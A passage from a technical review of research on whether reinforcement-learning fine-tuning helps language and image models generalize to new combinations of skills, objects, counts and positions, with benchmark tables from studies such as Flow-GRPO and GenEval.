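The SFT model solved about 24% of the longer commands when given ten attempts. GRPO with the composite reward solved about as many in one attempt, but almost no more with extra attempts. So GRPO seems to have made correct answers the SFT model could already produce more likely, without adding many new ones, much as the formula for the ideal tuned model would suggest. But ten attempts can easily miss rare correct answers. If the SFT model solved a command once in 100 attempts on average, all ten attempts would fail about 90% of the time.

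The wrong answers help explain why SFT ranked correct ones too low. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the SFT models' errors contained more of the three-token sequences common in training. In Yang and colleagues' spatial puzzles, a model similarly replaced a new pairing with a familiar one. GRPO reduced this tendency, and the composite reward reduced it further on CFQ.

### Training on single operations

Fu and Liu trained their models on many combinations, but not the ones in the test. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Yu He and colleagues studied what happens when training contains only the parts.

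Their tasks use five common data structures: arrays, binary search trees, Bloom filters, hashmaps and heaps. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a chain, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on chains, using GRPO with a binary reward and the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and test problems had lengths of up to 30, where length is the number of operations in a chain or the size of the starting data in a single-operation task.

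When the chains consisted only of repeated insertions, the copy trained on single insertions improved on those but only marginally on chains. The copy trained on chains improved on both.

The gap widened when chains mixed insertions with deletions. Training on single operations helped little or not at all with these chains, and accuracy stayed close to the base model's however often a chain switched between the two operations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Extra practice on the parts doesn't explain the gap. Chain training includes more operations per problem, but both kinds of training led to similar accuracy on single operations.

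The hardest tasks had branches. To build a segment tree, for example, a model computes a summary, such as a total, of each short stretch of a list, then merges these into summaries of longer stretches. All the models performed the separate steps almost perfectly. On the full task, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps quickly fell to nearly zero as problems grew. The copy trained on full problems did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

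The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on chains, using worked solutions written by a program. SFT did well on chain lengths it had been trained on but much worse on longer chains, where reinforcement learning did better. Chain training improved accuracy only modestly when the test required new skills, such as handling points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a tree.

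A pilot study moved from data structures to tool use. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. Training on requests that need one call transferred poorly to requests that need several, while training on requests that need several worked for both. These calls run in parallel, so an error in one doesn't spoil the next. The poor transfer may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model tuned only on single calls learned to stop after one.

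### Why accurate steps can still make a wrong chain

Yu He and colleagues explain the gap with two ideas: errors accumulate along a chain, and chains lead to situations that single-operation training rarely covers. A situation here means an operation together with its input, such as deleting 2 from a tree that holds 5, 2 and 8. Write c for a situation and q(c) for its share of the single-operation training data. Let ε be the model's average error rate on that data. In a chain of T operations, let μₜ(c) be the probability that situation c arises at step t, given no mistakes so far. Then:

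P(the chain fails) ≤ C · ε, where C = the largest value over all c of [ μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c) ] / q(c)

The proof starts from the fact that a wrong final answer requires a first mistake at some step. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance of a mistake at that step when every earlier step was correct. Each of those chances is an average of the model's error rates over the situations that can arise at that step. The term ε combines the same error rates, but weights them by how often each situation arises in training. C is the largest ratio of how often a situation arises in chains to how often it arises in training, so the sum is at most C · ε.

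C can't be smaller than T, because each chain visits T situations, so the numerators add up to T over all situations, while the training shares add up to 1. If training covers situations in exactly the proportions that chains visit them, C equals T. A model with a 1% error rate then fails on at most 20% of 20-step chains, close to the 18% from the independence baseline. But if every chain passes once through a situation that makes up only one in 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000, and the formula guarantees nothing because its limit on the failure rate exceeds 100%.

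The worst case can occur. Suppose a chain inserts the numbers 1 to 20, in order, into an empty list, and a model gets every insertion right except the last. The model scores 95% on the 20 insertions as separate tasks but zero on the chain.

Transfer from whole chains to single operations is easier because every chain begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that first step always ruins the final answer, a model that gets 90% of chains right must get at least 90% of their first steps right. But if every chain starts from an empty tree, this guarantees accuracy only on insertion into an empty tree.

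Branching tasks require the model to choose which of several available steps to do next, a choice that never comes up in single-operation training. The formula doesn't include this choice, so a model with perfect accuracy on the separate steps could still fail the whole task.

The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the current operation and its input, but the other operations in a long prompt might make mistakes more likely. Because the formula gives an upper limit on failure, it explains why a model that does well on each operation can still do poorly on the combined task, but it doesn't predict how large the difference will be.

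### Three experiments on learning to combine

Three teams have asked more directly whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, conclude that training on parts can teach the whole. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text and gave each a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts brackets around each letter. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. The model wrote solutions with the definitions in view, and the researchers then trained it to reproduce the correct ones without the definitions. This form of SFT is called rejection fine-tuning.

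The team then divided the functions into two sets. They used reinforcement learning on problems from one set, and tested the model on combinations from the other. Training on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%. If the model could also combine them, the independence baseline for two functions would be 81%, but it got fewer than 25% right. On three or more functions, it scored close to zero.

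After training on pairs of functions, by contrast, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had not trained on those depths or combinations. Further rejection fine-tuning on pairs improved accuracy on three functions by less than one point.

Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of errors. On three-function problems, the models without it ignored the nesting in more than half of their answers. The model trained on pairs never ignored the nesting, but in 55% of its answers it followed the right structure and got a function wrong. String length may partly explain these errors. The model had learned the functions on strings of three to 10 letters, and some functions double a string's length, so later steps could involve longer inputs than any it had practised on.

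Skill at combining also carried over to Countdown, a game of building a target number from given numbers. The researchers taught another copy of the model basic Countdown with two numbers, and it solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and adding pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same training on pairs but no Countdown training failed completely.

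Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two kinds of mathematics problem at a time, then tested it on problems that need both skills. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%. On questions about rotated polygons, it rose by almost 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were around six points or less, and one pair of skills showed no gain. Two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the team replaced either skill with a related one.

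*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a more conditional result. The task was arithmetic on 11 symbols whose meanings change from problem to problem. Each problem asks the model either to carry out a series of steps or to undo them and recover an unknown number. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on both kinds with SFT, then used GRPO on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on these longer chains when the SFT data included some two-part chains. Without them, accuracy didn't improve at all, although the model could already solve the separate parts.

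Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a model can gain when reinforcement learning teaches it to choose among methods it already knows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained one model to work only forwards, another only backwards, and a third to use a random mixture of the two. They then trained all three with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The mixed model's accuracy rose from 47% to 96%, mainly because it learned to match the method to the problem. The forward-only model stayed at about 58%. The backward-only model went from 39% to 96% on problems that suit working backwards and stayed at 12% on the others.

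### What could explain the conflict

The setups differ in several ways at once:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Combinations in SFT before reinforcement learning | none | no SFT stage | none, or two-part chains |
| Combinations in reinforcement learning | two functions | none | three to five parts |
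| Problems for reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 1,000 per setting | 1,024 |
| Combinations in the test | up to eight functions | two skills merged into one problem | three to five parts |

The difference in results between Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues is the easier one to explain. Sun and colleagues left combined problems out of training, and when Yuan and colleagues did the same, their model failed too. Yuan and colleagues explain this by saying that a model needs some reward for solving combined problems.

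A combination counts as new only if training included every rule that joins parts in the test. Training on single functions alone doesn't meet this requirement, because the model never practises passing the output of one function to another. Poor results after such training suggest that models rarely work out the joining rule by themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that models can sometimes apply a rule they have practised to new parts, and these poor results don't contradict that.

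OMEGA's tests also require more than applying two methods in sequence. In one example, a model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial. It must then find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. The two polynomials share no real root, so a model that found every real root and compared the lists would get this wrong.

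The conflict between Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both used combinations in reinforcement learning. One likely cause is how often the models succeeded at the start, since GRPO needs some correct answers to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, and their model already solved 5% of the harder three-function problems. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five parts and drew eight answers per problem. If their model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a correct answer, leaving it almost nothing to learn from. Two-part examples in the SFT data could have raised success rates enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

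Pretraining may matter too. Nested functions are common in code, so Llama had probably seen many before either stage of training, even though the 25 functions were new. In that case, reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply a familiar rule to new functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' much smaller model may have learned less from pretraining. They also used a KL penalty (β = 0.05), while Yuan and colleagues used none and trained on about 50 times as many problems.

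To separate these explanations, researchers could give the smaller model SFT data with no chains, then start reinforcement learning on two-part chains. If the model then learned longer chains, the earlier failure came from starting with problems that were too hard. If it still failed, SFT examples of combining parts may be necessary for a model like this one.

Other recent results are mixed. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) studied models that write programs from a fixed set of functions. A few SFT examples were enough to teach the models to combine functions, as long as no shortcut could solve the examples. Ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the skill but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

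In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained their own model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew what was in its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance early on but then plateaued, as it had for Yuan and colleagues.

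These results also complicate Fu and Liu's finding that GRPO mostly reorders answers the model could already produce. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern on one- and two-function problems, where reinforcement learning's advantage shrank as the models got more attempts. On harder problems, the advantage grew. With five functions, it was four points with one attempt and about 25 points with roughly 1,000. Either pattern can occur, depending on how well the starting model does before training. A model that fails 1,000 times might still find the answer eventually, but a correct answer that rare is of little practical use.

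Two further studies tested longer or differently arranged combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. On chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. Three larger models gained between 10 and 27 points. But if the smallest model's accuracy on each problem in the chain had risen from 74% to 89%, the independence baseline would give the same gain, so the chain scores alone don't show that the model got better at combining problems.

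*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined length and structure separately in Countdown. It represented each solution as a tree, with an operation at each branching point. For example, (8 − 3) × (6 + 4) is balanced, while 8 × (7 − (6 ÷ 3)) has all its nesting on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from training. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and right-heavy trees remained difficult even among problems of equal depth. Averaging results over all problems of the same length would hide this weakness.

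### Breaking up the task at run time

These methods all store the ability to combine in the model's weights. Another approach is to break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps while the model is working on it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) proposes doing this with a harness, the software that controls what text a language model receives and what happens to its output.

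In an ordinary harness, the model's prompt includes everything that has happened so far, so a long task produces a long prompt that may be unlike anything in training. Zhang and colleagues used a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the full text outside the prompt. The main model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the results. To count the spam messages in a huge collection, the program might have each call label a small batch and then add up the totals. The researchers describe such a task as "locally in-distribution" because no single call handles much text, even though the collection may be far longer than any in training.

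They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions two to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often earned a higher reward in training but did poorly on the long versions. With the RLM, rewards rose more slowly, but rewards on the long versions stayed close to those on the short ones. The benefit also carried over to a different subject, since a model that had learned to sort questions into categories did better at sorting spam in texts about four times longer.

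Breaking up the task didn't always help. Another harness let the model hand work to other models, but training sometimes produced habits that suited only short tasks, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out a long list by hand. A harness that could run programs but not call other models did well when code could solve the whole problem, but did poorly when the task required judging the meaning of many separate passages.

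Zhang and colleagues then trained RLM-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on artificial tasks that imitate what a model encounters inside the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the model it was based on, Qwen3.8-27B, in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

This approach makes the individual calls easier, but the main model must still work out how to divide the task, which it learned to do in these experiments through reinforcement learning. The new tasks were longer versions of old ones, or had a similar structure in a different subject. Zhang and colleagues also define a familiar step loosely, as any prompt that a model can reasonably answer, whether or not it resembles a training example. A harness would help less with a problem like OMEGA's polynomials, where the hard part is finding the right steps.

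## Image models tested on objects, counts and combinations left out of tuning

Image models are harder to test than text models that give exact answers. Researchers have mostly held out something simpler than a pairing, such as a kind of object or a number, and checked whether tuning still helped with it.

### Human ratings of unseen objects

Lee and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of this kind. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on human judgments, then compared the tuned model with the original on 60 seen and 60 unseen prompts. Each model produced four pictures per prompt, and nine people judged which set matched the prompt better and which looked better, with ties allowed.

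The unseen prompts combined the five objects kept out of tuning (bears, wolves, tigers, rabbits and roses) with colours, numbers and places that the tuning had paired with other objects. For example, "A green colored tiger" combines a colour used in tuning with an object left out of it. Nearly all the test prompts paired one object with one property, so they couldn't show whether the model handled number, colour and place together.

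In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters said the tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better. The benefit barely shrank for new objects. On colour prompts, the tuned model won 59% of judgments for seen objects and 57% for unseen ones. Among seen objects, its biggest advantage was on count prompts, where it won 69% of judgments. The base model was weak at counting. When people marked its pictures for the tuning data, they accepted 34% for count prompts and 70% for colour prompts.

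Picture quality was slightly worse after tuning. At least seven raters preferred the look of the original model's pictures in 15% of comparisons and the tuned model's in 10%. Some of the tuned model's pictures had oversaturated colours or duplicated objects, and its pictures for a single prompt were sometimes less varied.

The team also tried to get the same benefit without tuning, by having the original model draw 16 pictures per prompt and the reward model pick the best four. For counts of seen objects, this worked about as well as tuning, with raters favouring the selected pictures in 35% of judgments and the tuned model's in 33%. For counts of unseen objects, raters favoured the tuned model's pictures in 53% of judgments and the selected pictures in 27%, although they more often preferred the look of the selected pictures. Tuning may have helped more with unseen objects, but the reward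 model may also have picked less reliably among pictures of objects missing from its own training. Results varied a lot around these averages, so the comparison needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the difference.

### Style spreads more easily than correct combinations

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Lee and colleagues' method treats this whole process as one decision and weights the finished picture by its reward. Black and colleagues treated every step as a separate decision, which allows training to use exact probabilities. Write c for the prompt, xₜ for the noisy picture with t steps to go, and x₀ for the finished picture. Training changes the network's weights in the direction given by the average of

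r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one denoising step more likely. Multiplying by the reward r makes that change larger for steps that led to better pictures. The researchers called this denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and it did much better than even repeated rounds of reward-weighted training.

Black and colleagues tuned an image model using a list of 45 common animals. When tuning it to match the prompt, they combined the animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. The improvement carried over to other subjects and to a new activity, taking an exam. They showed sample pictures instead of scores for the new activity, so there is no success rate for calculating a transfer ratio. Taking an exam is also an unseen primitive, because tuning never included it.

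DPOK, a similar method from the same year, mostly trained a separate model for each prompt and also tested these models on unseen prompts. But tuning on one prompt covers only the concepts in that prompt, so almost any new prompt includes a concept left out of tuning.

DRaFT, another method from 2023, adjusts an image model by following the reward's gradient directly. A style it learned on 45 animals spread to other subjects. A soft, painterly look can make any picture more attractive, whatever the prompt asks for, so if tuning gives every output that look, beauty scores will rise on teapots as well as on animals. Drawing a duck taking an exam requires a different kind of transfer, because the model must use both parts of the prompt and relate them. Higher beauty scores on unseen prompts are therefore almost no evidence that a model can handle new combinations, though a higher rate of correct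 pictures might be.

### How Flow-GRPO works

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that a program could calculate. This brought image experiments closer to the text tasks, because a program could mark an image wrong if, for example, it showed three dogs when the prompt asked for four.

The model uses flow matching, in which a network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed to move from noise towards a picture. Once the prompt and starting noise are fixed, so is the path. GRPO needs varied attempts at each prompt and a probability for every step, so the team added fresh noise along the way:

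x_new = x + [ v + (σ² / 2t) · (x + (1 − t) · v) ] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

In this formula, x is the current noisy picture, v is the velocity, ε is the fresh noise and σ is the noise's strength. The time t falls from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished picture, so Δt is negative. When σ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary path, x + v · Δt. The σ² term corrects for the added noise, so across many samples the pictures have the same distribution as before. Each step is now a random draw around a known centre, so its probability is easy to calculate.

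The model draws 24 pictures for each prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards. Each picture took 10 steps in training and 40 in testing. Ten-step pictures look rougher but are good enough to compare, and using them made training more than four times faster.

The reward came from the grading program of GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts. An object detector finds the objects in a picture, and rules then check their number, colour and position. For counting, the reward is

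r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

A picture of three dogs earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For colour and position prompts, a picture earns part of the reward for the right objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. Zhang and Liu examined the released code and measured how often pictures for position prompts reached each level:

| What the picture contains | Reward | Before tuning | After tuning |
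|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects once, arranged as requested | 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| Both objects once, arranged differently | 0.75 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| One object missing or doubled | 0.33 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Larger counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% | 0.5% |

Partial credit lets the model learn from prompts it never gets fully right. If none of the 24 pictures has the cup left of the umbrella, the model can still learn from their rewards to draw both objects, but it has to learn where to put them from prompts where some attempts get the placement right.

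Liu and colleagues generated the tuning prompts by randomly filling in GenEval's own templates. They sampled more of the kinds of prompt that the base model handled poorly, and position prompts made up the largest share. They also removed duplicates of the test prompts, including reordered ones.

Flow-GRPO raised the score on the ordinary test from 63% to 95%. It also beat SFT, which trained on the best picture in each group, and DPO, which trained on the best and worst. The team didn't repeat these comparisons on held-out objects, so the results don't show which method transfers best.

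### What the KL penalty protects

Liu and colleagues trained the model with and without a KL penalty, then measured its general picture quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates. Higher is better on every measure in the table.

| Measure | Before tuning | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
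| Beauty (Aesthetic Score) | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

The models trained with and without the penalty both reach a GenEval score of 0.95, but the one trained without it produces clearly worse pictures on other prompts. Stopping training early isn't a substitute for the penalty, because the penalized model can reach the same high reward without losing quality, although it needs longer training.

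When the team tuned on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, leaving out the penalty had a different effect. Picture quality held up, but the outputs converged on one style, an extreme case of style transfer, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

Zhang and Liu found similar problems in the GenEval version trained without a penalty. Every picture they examined had the same pale background. The success rate on "a white sandwich" fell from 28% to 3%, whereas the penalized version reached 84%. Even with the penalty, though, a measure of the differences between pictures for the same prompt fell by a third. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because wrong pictures can be wrong in many ways and the tuned model makes fewer of them.

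### Objects left out of tuning

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned the model on prompts about 60 object classes and tested it on 20 others. The table gives the two measures of transfer and compares the results with those on the ordinary test, where tuning could include every class.

| Kind of prompt | Ordinary test | Unseen objects | Transfer ratio | Share of headroom: ordinary | Share of headroom: unseen |
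|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78% → 99% | 73% → 94% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Counting | 50% → 95% | 53% → 86% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One coloured object | 81% → 92% | 87% → 97% | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Position | 24% → 99% | 26% → 84% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Two coloured objects | 52% → 86% | 47% → 77% | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Overall | 63% → 95% | 64% → 90% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

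About four-fifths of the overall gain carried over. The model's success rate on position more than tripled, even though it had never been tuned on placing any of the test objects. It must have learned something about "left of" and "above" that doesn't depend on a particular object.

The results in the two columns come from different training runs and different objects, so the ratios are only approximate. The same detector supplied the training reward and scored the test.

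In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a different kind of model. Their base model, FUDOKI, represents a picture as 576 codes from a fixed vocabulary and revises them step by step. They also split GenEval's 80 object classes into 60 for tuning and 20 for testing. The score on unseen objects rose from 56% to 77%.

On the ordinary test, the same method raised FUDOKI's score from 61% to 93%. That gives a transfer ratio of about 0.66, compared with 0.81 for Flow-GRPO. The difference is larger in the share of headroom that tuning closed on unseen objects, which was 48% for FUDOKI and 72% for Stable Diffusion.

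FUDOKI's difficulty drawing some of the objects may explain part of the difference. When a prompt asked for one unseen object, its success rate was 74% before tuning and 76% afterwards, while Stable Diffusion's was 96% before tuning. Tuning on other objects can teach a model to position an unseen object, such as a toaster, but may not improve its ability to draw that object. This can't be the whole explanation, since FUDOKI reached 78% on prompts for two unseen objects. The models also differ in training procedure and sampling, and neither paper repeats its held-out experiment with several training seeds.

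### Counts beyond the training range

Liu and colleagues also tuned the model on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six. The success rate on the test prompts rose from 13% to 48%, compared with a rise from 50% to 95% on ordinary counting prompts.

| | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four objects | 50% | 95% | 45 points | 0.90 |
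| Five or six objects | 13% | 48% | 35 points | 0.40 |

The transfer ratio is 35/45, or 0.78, so by this measure the transfer is nearly as good as it was for unseen objects. The share of headroom is less favourable, since more than half of the requests for five or six objects still fail. The low starting point doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Tuning multiplied the odds of success on the ordinary counting prompts by 19, and the same factor would have raised the success rate for five or six objects from 13% to about 74%.

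These figures also come from different training runs, and results can vary widely from run to run. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image models from scratch, with no preference tuning. One model learned to draw two to seven circles perfectly, and the researchers then asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Accuracy on these new counts averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points across three training runs. One run failed on every new count except zero. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't change accuracy on new values by more than the noise.

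A new number is an unseen primitive, like a new object. If a model is tuned on counts of two to four, asking it for "five dogs" tests whether it can extend a pattern, which is harder than combining a number and an object that appeared separately in tuning.

### New strings of familiar letters

Written text is another kind of combination. Liu and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the model on 20,000 prompts for signs with particular words on them, using a reward based on how many characters were wrong. On new prompts, character-level accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

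Zhang and Liu applied a stricter test to 200 of the held-out prompts, counting a picture as correct only if the whole string was right. The success rate rose from 19% to 64% overall, and from 10% to 51% on strings of 17 or more characters. Of the 42 strings that the base model never got right in 32 attempts, the tuned model got 37 right at least once.

For strings of 14 to 16 characters, the success rate rose from 16% to 65%. Most of this gain could come from drawing individual letters more accurately rather than from combining them better. If errors on each character were independent, raising accuracy per character from about 88% to 97% would produce the same gain on a 15-character string. Nobody controlled which words or letter sequences occurred in tuning, so many of the new strings may be made up of familiar words.

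### Transfer to another benchmark

The T2I-CompBench++ benchmark has a wider range of objects and relations than GenEval. Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-tuned models on it, as did Wan and colleagues. The table gives the change in each score, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: before | Change | FUDOKI: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in two dimensions | 0.285 | +0.260 | 0.103 | +0.177 |
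| Number | 0.593 | +0.083 | 0.378 | +0.059 |
| Position in three dimensions | 0.374 | +0.073 | 0.216 | +0.090 |
| Shape | 0.567 | +0.046 | 0.349 | +0.046 |
| Colour | 0.799 | +0.039 | 0.464 | +0.089 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | +0.005 | 0.285 | +0.008 |
| Texture | 0.734 | −0.010 | 0.430 | +0.076 |

Both models improved most on two-dimensional position, which their tuning had covered heavily. Liu and colleagues stress that the benchmark's objects and relations differ substantially from the tuning data, while Wan and colleagues say FUDOKI gained because the benchmark's colour, position and number prompts resemble those used in tuning. Both descriptions fit the results if the models learned a few rules from tuning that work with many objects, such as how to place one thing left of another.

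Non-spatial relations, such as one person watching another, hardly improved. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because different models get very similar scores in this category. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, three untuned models scored between 0.313 and 0.315 on non-spatial relations, but between 0.51 and 0.80 on colour. Even a gain of 0.005 is more than twice the range of those three non-spatial scores.

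Texture scores fell slightly for Stable Diffusion and rose for FUDOKI, though the tuning reward never measured texture. FUDOKI started much lower, so a general improvement in picture quality may have helped it more. However, the GenEval tuning did not raise FUDOKI's score on DPG-Bench, which uses longer and more complicated prompts. The score was 77.95 out of 100 before the tuning and 77.86 after it.

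### Pairings of familiar parts

Testing a model on unseen objects is different from testing it on unseen pairings. A model tuned on green dogs and blue dogs but no red ones might learn to favour the colours it practised and become worse at drawing red dogs. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in their spatial puzzles, where a model replaced new pairings with familiar ones. An object that never appears in tuning doesn't pose this problem, because the model hasn't practised drawing it in any colour. Good results on unseen objects are therefore evidence of transfer to new pairings, but they don't establish it.

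Flow-GRPO's ordinary test includes a test of new pairings, although its designers don't present it as one. Zhang and Liu counted 33,199 different prompts in the released tuning data and found none of GenEval's 553 test prompts among them. Different kinds of test prompts were new in different ways.

For counting, the tuning data had only 160 different prompts. GenEval's counting prompts combine a number from two to four with one of 80 object classes, which makes 240 possible prompts. The test uses 80 of these, so tuning seems to have covered all of the other 160. For example, "four benches" was new, but benches and groups of four were both familiar.

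The success rate on these new pairings rose from 55% to 94%. Nobody has published the rate on the 160 practised pairings. If the base model also succeeded on 55% of those, tuning could have added at most 45 points, and the transfer ratio would be at least 39/45, or 0.87. This is strong transfer, but the conditions were favourable. Tuning covered two-thirds of all pairings and repeated each one many times. The base model could also already succeed at least once in eight attempts on 94% of prompts, so tuning mainly made it more reliable.

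The colour test holds out complete prompts rather than pairings of colour and object. "A purple bear" was never a complete prompt in tuning, but about 9,000 tuning prompts asked for two coloured objects. Ten colours and 80 objects make 800 possible pairings, so each occurred in about 22 of those prompts on average. The tests with two coloured objects mostly combine two familiar pairings in a new way, and success on them rose from 37% to 79%.

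Position prompts overlap even more with the tuning data. There are 25,280 ways to put one of 80 objects left of, right of, above or below another, and the tuning data included roughly 20,600 of them. If "a cup left of an umbrella" is in the test, tuning probably included most of the seven other arrangements of a cup and an umbrella. One of these, "an umbrella right of a cup", describes the same picture. The rise from 16% to 94% shows that the model learned to place objects, but it doesn't show that the model could place two objects that never appeared together in tuning.

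Zhang and Liu's own training runs come closer to testing that. They tuned a model only on prompts about the positions of objects from 60 classes, then tested it on pairs of objects from those classes and on pairs from the other 20. Before tuning, the model had the same success rate on both groups of prompts.

| Images generated in training | Both objects in tuning | Neither object in tuning |
|---|---|---|
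| None | 17% | 17% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% |

By the end, the gain was 37 points with familiar objects and 25 with new ones, a transfer ratio of 0.68. Both groups started at 17%, so the ratio is the same when each gain is measured as a share of headroom. Both groups were also tested on the same model, which removes the main weakness of the comparisons above.

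After 26,000 images, the gap had not yet appeared and transfer looked complete, but only because the model had learned so little. A short training run could easily give a misleading result. Prompts with one familiar object and one new one reached 40%, no better than prompts with two new ones.

The most direct evidence on new arrangements of familiar objects comes from only nine prompts. They were absent from tuning, and the model did as well on them as on the others. Tuning may still have included the same two objects as a given prompt in another arrangement.

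Sethi and colleagues varied how much of the grid their from-scratch models were trained on, using combinations of properties such as colour and shape. Models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. *Lens* (2026) reports a related result for reinforcement learning on a large image model. Its developers removed all prompts involving written text from a broad tuning set and concluded that narrower coverage limits generalization. However, removing a whole category doesn't test new pairings within the categories that remain.

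None of the studies described here tuned a model on human preferences and then tested it on held-out pairings of familiar concepts. Lee and colleagues used human judgments throughout but held out objects rather than pairings. Flow-GRPO's counting test did hold out pairings, but an object detector supplied both the reward and the score, so the test can't show how well tuning with a learned reward model would work on new pairings.

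## Image models on standard benchmarks and on reworded prompts

Most studies of tuned image models report scores on public benchmarks, usually GenEval or T2I-CompBench++, rather than holding out chosen combinations of concepts from tuning. These benchmarks make models easy to compare. A higher score may mean that tuning helps with new requests, but it may also mean that the tuning prompts closely resembled the test prompts and that the same program graded the images in both tuning and testing.

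### How the two benchmarks work

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, made the benchmark's 553 prompts by filling six templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions.

| Template | Prompts | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a [object] | 80 | the object is there |
| a photo of a [object] and a [object] | 99 | both objects are there |
| a photo of [number] [object]s | 80 | the number is exact |
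| a photo of a [colour] [object] | 94 | the object has the right colour |
| a photo of a [object] [position] a [object] | 100 | both are there, in the right arrangement |
| a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object] | 100 | each object has its own colour |

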